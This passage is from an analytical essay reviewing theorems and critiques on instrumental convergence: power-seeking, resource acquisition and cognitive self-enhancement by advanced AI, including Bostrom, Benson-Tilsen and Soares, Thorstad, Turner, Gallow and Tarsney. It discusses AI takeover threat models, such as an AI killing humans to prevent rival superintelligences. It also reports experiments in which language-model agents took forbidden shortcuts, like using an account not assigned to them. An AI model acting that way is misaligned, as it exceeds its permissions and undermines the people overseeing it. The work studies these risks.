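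His point about threat durability is that a danger counts for less if designers can easily fix it. He suggests bounding the agent's utility, making the agent averse to risk, or giving it moral constraints. The first two would achieve little by themselves in the model. Utility is already bounded because the number of states is finite, and there is no risk to avoid because the outcome of every strategy is certain. He also proposes that the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and then either multiply the act's utility by γ or γ², or ignore the act if γ is too low.

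This might work if the agent's estimates of γ were good, but an agent that compares a huge number of plans will tend to select those for which it has overestimated γ. The proposal is also close to what Benson-Tilsen and Soares recommend, since an agent built this way no longer simply maximizes its original utility function. The disagreement is about how hard such a fix would be, which the theorems don't address.

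### The assumptions about the environment

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but finds the existing theorems too specific. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, so a result that depends on separate regions and particular resource rules can give it only limited support.

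A more general model would make it harder to check when the best plan includes taking resources from a region, because that check depends on the current model's regions and resource rules.

Tarsney also complains that the theorems in this literature assume an agent that maximizes a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. That objection doesn't apply to this paper, in which only the final state counts. But the model has a similar restriction because it adds up separate utilities for each region. It therefore can't represent an agent that wants two regions to match, whatever pattern they have.

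The model is marginal to Thorstad's argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which concentrates on later theorems by Turner and colleagues, on which most subsequent work builds. In a footnote, Thorstad offers, on request, a longer version that argues against Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

### Would a high weight protect people?

Thorstad's remaining objection from 2024, designer neutrality, concerns where the agent's values come from. The Bit Universe model takes the agent's weights for each region as given. Thorstad sees no reason to expect human designers to give their own region a low weight. He says they would naturally make it high, and "it would be a simple matter for them to do so". The agent would then move resources into the human region from places it cared about less, which he considers "not obviously a bad thing".

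In the last row of the invented case, with a weight of 2, the agent burns nothing in h and spends energy from region a on it, as Thorstad expects, but it also changes h from 0110 to 1111. The people there are better off if they wanted more 1s, but if they wanted the pattern they had, they have lost it, and a weight of 2,000 would make no difference. A high weight stops the agent from stripping the region for use elsewhere, but the agent still optimizes its own measure of how well the region is doing, so the designers would have to get that measure right as well as the weight.

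In Thorstad's restatement of the Bit Universe, unlike in the original, the agent can burn only 1s and adds up utility over time. With a weight of 2, it would leave h at 0110 in this example, because region a contains no 1s to burn. But if region a started as 1100, the agent would burn both of its 1s and turn h into 1111 under his rules too. His five objections don't depend on these changes, since they concern how much the agent cares about people and who decides that.

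The assumption of independent preferences was meant to settle whether designers could get the measure right. Thorstad replies that the paper doesn't argue for that assumption in enough detail, and his 2026 paper gives a reason to doubt it. He argues that designers might well specify a goal disastrously if they had to write it as a formula, but that advanced systems may not need to receive their goals in that form. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked if it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

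The example is good evidence that a language model can understand what people mean by a goal. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do when pursuing one, and Thorstad himself had distinguished moral understanding from moral motivation in 2024. But it does count against treating human and machine preferences as independent, because the utility function of a system that learns from human writing and answers to human designers is not drawn at random from all possible ones.

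Neither Benson-Tilsen nor Soares appears to have answered Thorstad in print. *But why would the AI kill us?*, which Soares wrote before Thorstad's critique, is the closest thing to a reply. It repeats the arguments about abundance and trade for an AI that is completely indifferent to humanity, and adds two that the model leaves out. One is that an AI that took the sun's energy would freeze the biosphere without touching it, whereas regions in the model can't affect one another directly. The other is that people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival, which would give the existing one a reason to get rid of them.

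In the comments, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. He argued that even a tiny preference for human survival would outweigh that gain, and he found it hard to be confident that an AI would lack one. He still thought an AI takeover had roughly a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, mainly because AIs might fight one another, kill people while taking over, or have preferences that conflict with human survival.

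In the terms of Theorem 3, Christiano's claim is that an AI would gain so little from the human region that almost any concern for the region would outweigh the gain. Soares replied that his post was about an AI with no concern at all. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expected such an AI to build an optimized facsimile of humanity, which he counted as killing us.

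## Why the model says little about cognitive self-enhancement, and what later work adds

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems give very little support to the claim that an advanced AI system would be driven to improve its own thinking, because the agent in their model already chooses perfectly. The theorems can seem to support it because the paper's abstract lists computing power among the things that advanced AI would have an incentive to acquire, and an AI system thinks by computing.

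### Hardware, technology and reasoning

An AI system could become more effective by running on more computers, obtaining better technology, or reasoning better with what it has. The model can represent extra computers and better technology as items in the agent's pool that make further actions available, like the axe or the smelter. It cannot represent better reasoning, which improves the agent's choice among actions it could already take.

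Suppose a region contains a safe that has a four-digit code and locks permanently after one wrong try, and that opening it gives a utility of 1. A person who doesn't know the code has one chance in 10,000 of opening the safe, so an attempt has an expected utility of 0.0001. Learning the code first would add 0.9999. In the model, entering each code is a separate action with a fixed result, and the agent follows the best feasible strategy, so it enters the right code immediately. Learning the code first would add nothing, because the agent already acts as if it knew the code.

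The same holds for any information. In a footnote, Bostrom gives the standard measure of what information is worth:

value of information = EU(best decision with it) − EU(best decision without it)

In the model, both terms equal the utility of the best feasible strategy, so their difference is always zero. Further thinking is also worthless, because no better strategy is left to find.

A modeler could get around this by making the code an item in the pool and letting only an agent that holds it open the safe. The agent would then have a reason to obtain the code, and Theorem 2 might apply. But the code would work like a key. The agent would already know where to get it and what it opens, so obtaining it would not improve the agent's reasoning.

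The model also places the agent outside its universe. No region contains the agent's mind, so no action can improve or damage its reasoning. The theorems require a "cheap lunch", in which the agent gets back all the resources it uses at every step, whereas self-improvement usually uses up time and energy before it brings any benefit. The proof of Theorem 2 can be extended to investments like the solar panels, but only when they produce resources that the agent then uses elsewhere, so it would not cover an upgrade that only improved the agent's decisions.

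### What the authors conceded

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged most of this. They wrote that extending the model to agents with limited reasoning might reveal convergent instrumental goals that apply only to such agents, such as gaining computing power, becoming more rational, and getting information about logical truths that are hard to compute. For example, whether a very large number is prime follows from known facts, but working it out may take a long time. So they expected to find the incentives closest to cognitive self-enhancement, if at all, in a different model.

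Benson-Tilsen and Soares said that giving the agent "special status in the laws of physics" makes it awkward to analyze self-preservation or "intelligence enhancement". They suggested one way to represent computing power in the model: the agent's actions normally have an effect only once every hundred turns, but it can act more often if it acquires certain resources. They called this somewhat ad hoc and said they would prefer a model in which the agent is part of its environment. As starting points, they mentioned Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's work on embedded intelligence and reflective oracles, a framework for agents that reason about an environment containing them.

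The Bit Universe can illustrate this workaround. Burning a bit there yields one unit of energy, and flipping a bit uses one. Suppose region a starts as 0000, the agent wants 1s there, and it can burn four spare bits in another region whose contents don't matter to it. A slow agent that can act only every 100th turn burns its first spare bit on turn 100, flips its first 0 on turn 200 while burning another bit, and flips its second 0 on turn 300. A fast agent that acts every turn has flipped all four 0s by turn 5.

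If region a freezes after turn 300, the fast agent gets four 1s and the slow agent gets two. Without the freeze, the slow agent also gets four, finishing on turn 500, so speed gives no advantage.

Now suppose the slow agent can trade one unit of energy for a faster processor. It burns a bit on turn 100, makes the trade on turn 200 while burning a second bit, and then acts every turn. It ends with three 1s because it spent a quarter of its energy on the processor.

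| | Stays slow | Fast from the start | Buys speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region a freezes after turn 300 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| No deadline | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The processor is worth acquiring only with the deadline. It gives the agent more turns, not a better plan. The fast and slow agents both know the best plan from the start, and the fast one carries it out sooner. This workaround therefore covers computing power as hardware but still gives no value to better reasoning.

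### Bostrom's exceptions

Bostrom's informal argument for cognitive enhancement assumes that the agent can make mistakes, so better reasoning can improve its decisions. He qualified this argument more heavily than those for the other four instrumental goals.

He saw no general reason for an agent to make its beliefs fully consistent. If its probabilities break the rules of probability theory, a clever bookmaker can offer it bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by staying inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing it. Omohundro had expected self-modifying systems to repair such irrationalities in advance, provided the repair didn't take too many resources.

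Intelligence and knowledge also take time to acquire and resources to store and run, so an agent may prefer to have less of them. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An agent might also have a final goal of staying ignorant of something, or might benefit from ignorance when dealing with others who can see what it knows. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model is an extreme case of this, since it behaves as if an infallible adviser had told it the best strategy.

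Bostrom's strongest claim about cognitive enhancement concerns an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Enhancement might let such an agent shape the future of life and the resources of the accessible universe. Bostrom concluded that, "at least in this special case", a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on enhancement. For ordinary agents, he thought its value depended on their circumstances and what they would have to give up for it.

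### Keeping options open

Later models dropped the regions and resource rules. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. Its current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward in the long run.

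They measured the power a state gives an agent by averaging, over many possible reward functions, how well the agent could do from there. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. If it can choose which of two states to stay in, it takes the better one and can expect 2/3.

Their main argument uses symmetry. Suppose going right gives the agent a copy of every option it has on the left, plus some more. For any reward function that makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives another that makes right better. Left is therefore better for at most half of the rearrangements of a reward function. The same reasoning implies that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward in Pac-Man avoids dying, because "game over"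 is a single state and staying alive leads to thousands of others.

Turner and colleagues provide a way to define what "most" goals favor, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares lacked, and they allow actions to have uncertain results. Their definition counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, though they acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their main theorems still don't cover better reasoning, because the agent always sees which state it is in and already follows an optimal policy. They left partly hidden environments and imperfect policies to future work, but said they expected their key conclusions to carry over.

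### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined cognitive enhancement directly and found no general tendency toward it. He asked when it would be rational to pursue enhancement, not just whether it would be useful to have, a distinction Thorstad also draws.

Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It shouldn't stop to enhance its cognition, because you would wait longer for your milk. He adds that having more options can be a burden, since choosing among them takes longer. This burden doesn't arise in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, where deliberation uses no time or resources.

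One example can't refute a claim about most goals, so Gallow asked what an ideally rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He assumed that

- no possible world is expected to satisfy the agent better than any other;
- the agent is as likely to value a world at a given amount above the average as at the same amount below it;
- how much it values one world is no guide to how much it values another.

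Under these assumptions, for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more acts, some can still be likelier than others to come out on top. If the desires follow a normal distribution, the agent leans toward acts that leave less to chance. The possible expected utilities of an act A have a spread proportional to

√(Σ P_A(W)²), with the sum running over all worlds W,

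where P_A(W) is the probability of world W if the agent does A. An act that is certain to bring about one world scores 1, and an act with four equally likely results scores 1/2. The wider spread makes the certain act likelier to be the best of the bunch, and likelier to be the worst.

Gallow found two further tendencies in decisions with several stages, one toward choices that allow more choices later and another, in many cases, toward preserving present desires. He found no tendency toward cognitive enhancement. If anything, he argued, enhancement leaves more to chance, because the agent can't tell in advance what it will choose once it is smarter.

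That last argument is doubtful. A doctor who orders a test before choosing between two treatments doesn't know which one she will choose, and that is why the test is useful. It also gives her four plans instead of two, since she can choose either treatment after either result. Other things being equal, Gallow's tendency toward having more choices later should therefore favor getting information, even if the tendency to leave less to chance doesn't.

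His result also depends heavily on his assumptions about desires. He treats the value an agent assigns to a world where it upgrades itself and cures cancer as unrelated to the value it assigns to a world where it cures cancer without upgrading. This is a reasonable way to represent total ignorance about what an agent wants, but it leaves out the ordinary reason for self-improvement, which is to get more of something the agent would value either way. The result undermines the claim that rationality alone pushes an agent toward enhancement, but it has less bearing on an agent known to want cancer cured.

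### Free information

Tarsney reached a more favorable conclusion in 2025 with a weaker notion of randomness. His agent maximizes expected utility in decision trees with a finite number of steps. Its utility function is random in the sense that no outcome is favored in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Unlike Gallow, he did not assume that the agent's values for different outcomes are independent.

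In this framework, an agent's position is defined by the lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries improve on the smaller set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set and will accept some risk to reach it.

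Tarsney applied this to information, including what an agent gains when cognitive self-improvement lets it extract more from evidence it already has. Suppose the agent can learn the code to the safe for free. It keeps every lottery it had before, because it can still enter a random code or walk away. It may also gain a lottery that opens the safe for certain. Free information therefore never shrinks the set of lotteries available to the agent. Tarsney connects this result to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximizer.

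This is the closest any of these theorems comes to cognitive self-enhancement, and it assigns a value to better knowledge, which the 2015–2016 model cannot do. But it relies on some convenient assumptions. The agent gives up nothing to get the improvement. It is also certain that its utilities won't change and that it will keep maximizing expected utility, which excludes Omohundro's worry that a modification could subtly alter the system's goals. Tarsney also treats reasoning as an experiment with an unknown result. This is a sensible approximation, but a perfect reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion its evidence supports.

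Tarsney conceded that most if not all real choices involve tradeoffs. An agent that must give up half its machinery to get a better planner gains access to some lotteries and loses access to others. He proved that no ranking of positions by power can cover every such case and still predict what random agents prefer. An agent that is content with most outcomes mainly wants protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants better odds of the few it likes. Tarsney thought the prediction would work better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which is close to Bostrom's special case. In a world of many competing agents, it might be of little use for predicting what they would do.

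### Agents that rewrite themselves

Some recent formal work includes the agent's mind in the model and finds reasons for caution. In the setup of *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), an agent learns from examples and rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, which might be how well it fits the data so far or how efficiently it runs. An edit can pass this test and still damage the agent's ability to learn.

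For example, an agent fitting a curve to ten points can, if it allows itself ever more complicated curves, eventually fit all ten exactly but predict the eleventh badly. The agent is guaranteed to learn from any source of data only if there is a fixed limit on how complicated its models can become. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) restates this condition and applies it to human oversight. If self-edits can expand the agent's capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer change how it behaves in new cases.

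*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that there is also a limit to how thoroughly an agent can check its edits. Suppose a computable checker compares the current program with a proposed replacement and always gives an answer. If programs can refer to themselves, the checker can't be both sound (approving only real improvements) and complete (approving all of them). The proof constructs a replacement that runs the checker on itself, then performs better than the current program if the checker rejects it and no better if the checker approves it.

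A cautious agent can still improve itself by accepting only the edits it can verify, but it will miss some good ones. These results concern what can go wrong when an agent tries to improve itself, which is among the downsides that Bostrom and Gallow said it has to weigh. They don't measure how often an agent would have an incentive to try.

### Evidence from current systems

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether AI agents take useful shortcuts that nobody asked them to take. They gave ten language models seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a job to train an AI model before a deadline. The official procedure was to request more computing quota, and the shortcut was to submit the job under an account with higher limits that wasn't assigned to the agent. Each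 task came in eight versions, which varied, for example, whether the rules forbade the shortcut and whether the official procedure worked. Each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three tasks accounted for 73 cases, and the other four, including the one about computing quota, accounted for the remaining 13. The models therefore took extra computing power in at most 13 of the 240 runs of the quota task.

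The shortcut's usefulness made a clear difference. When the official route was blocked, cases rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if the shortcut no longer helped than if it did. Telling the models that the task was critical had no effect.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that such behavior doesn't by itself confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. It doesn't test Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems either, since those concern an agent that has a known utility function and always finds the best strategy. The computing power in the quota task was for a training job, so taking it would not have made the agent smarter.

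Two other experiments did involve self-improvement, but the researchers had set the systems up for it. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that rewrite their own code to score better on tasks such as grading Olympiad-level mathematics. Without being explicitly told to, they built tools for measuring their own performance and for passing knowledge on to later versions. This is good evidence that a system can do better at a task by improving how it improves itself, at least if it already has permission to edit itself.

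*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which six models repeatedly modified themselves under different instructions. The stopping point depended mainly on the model. The models settled most often in the "freedom" condition, which gave them no particular direction to improve in. A general drive toward self-improvement should have kept them going there. This evidence is limited because there were few runs and each model had unknown default behavior set by its provider.
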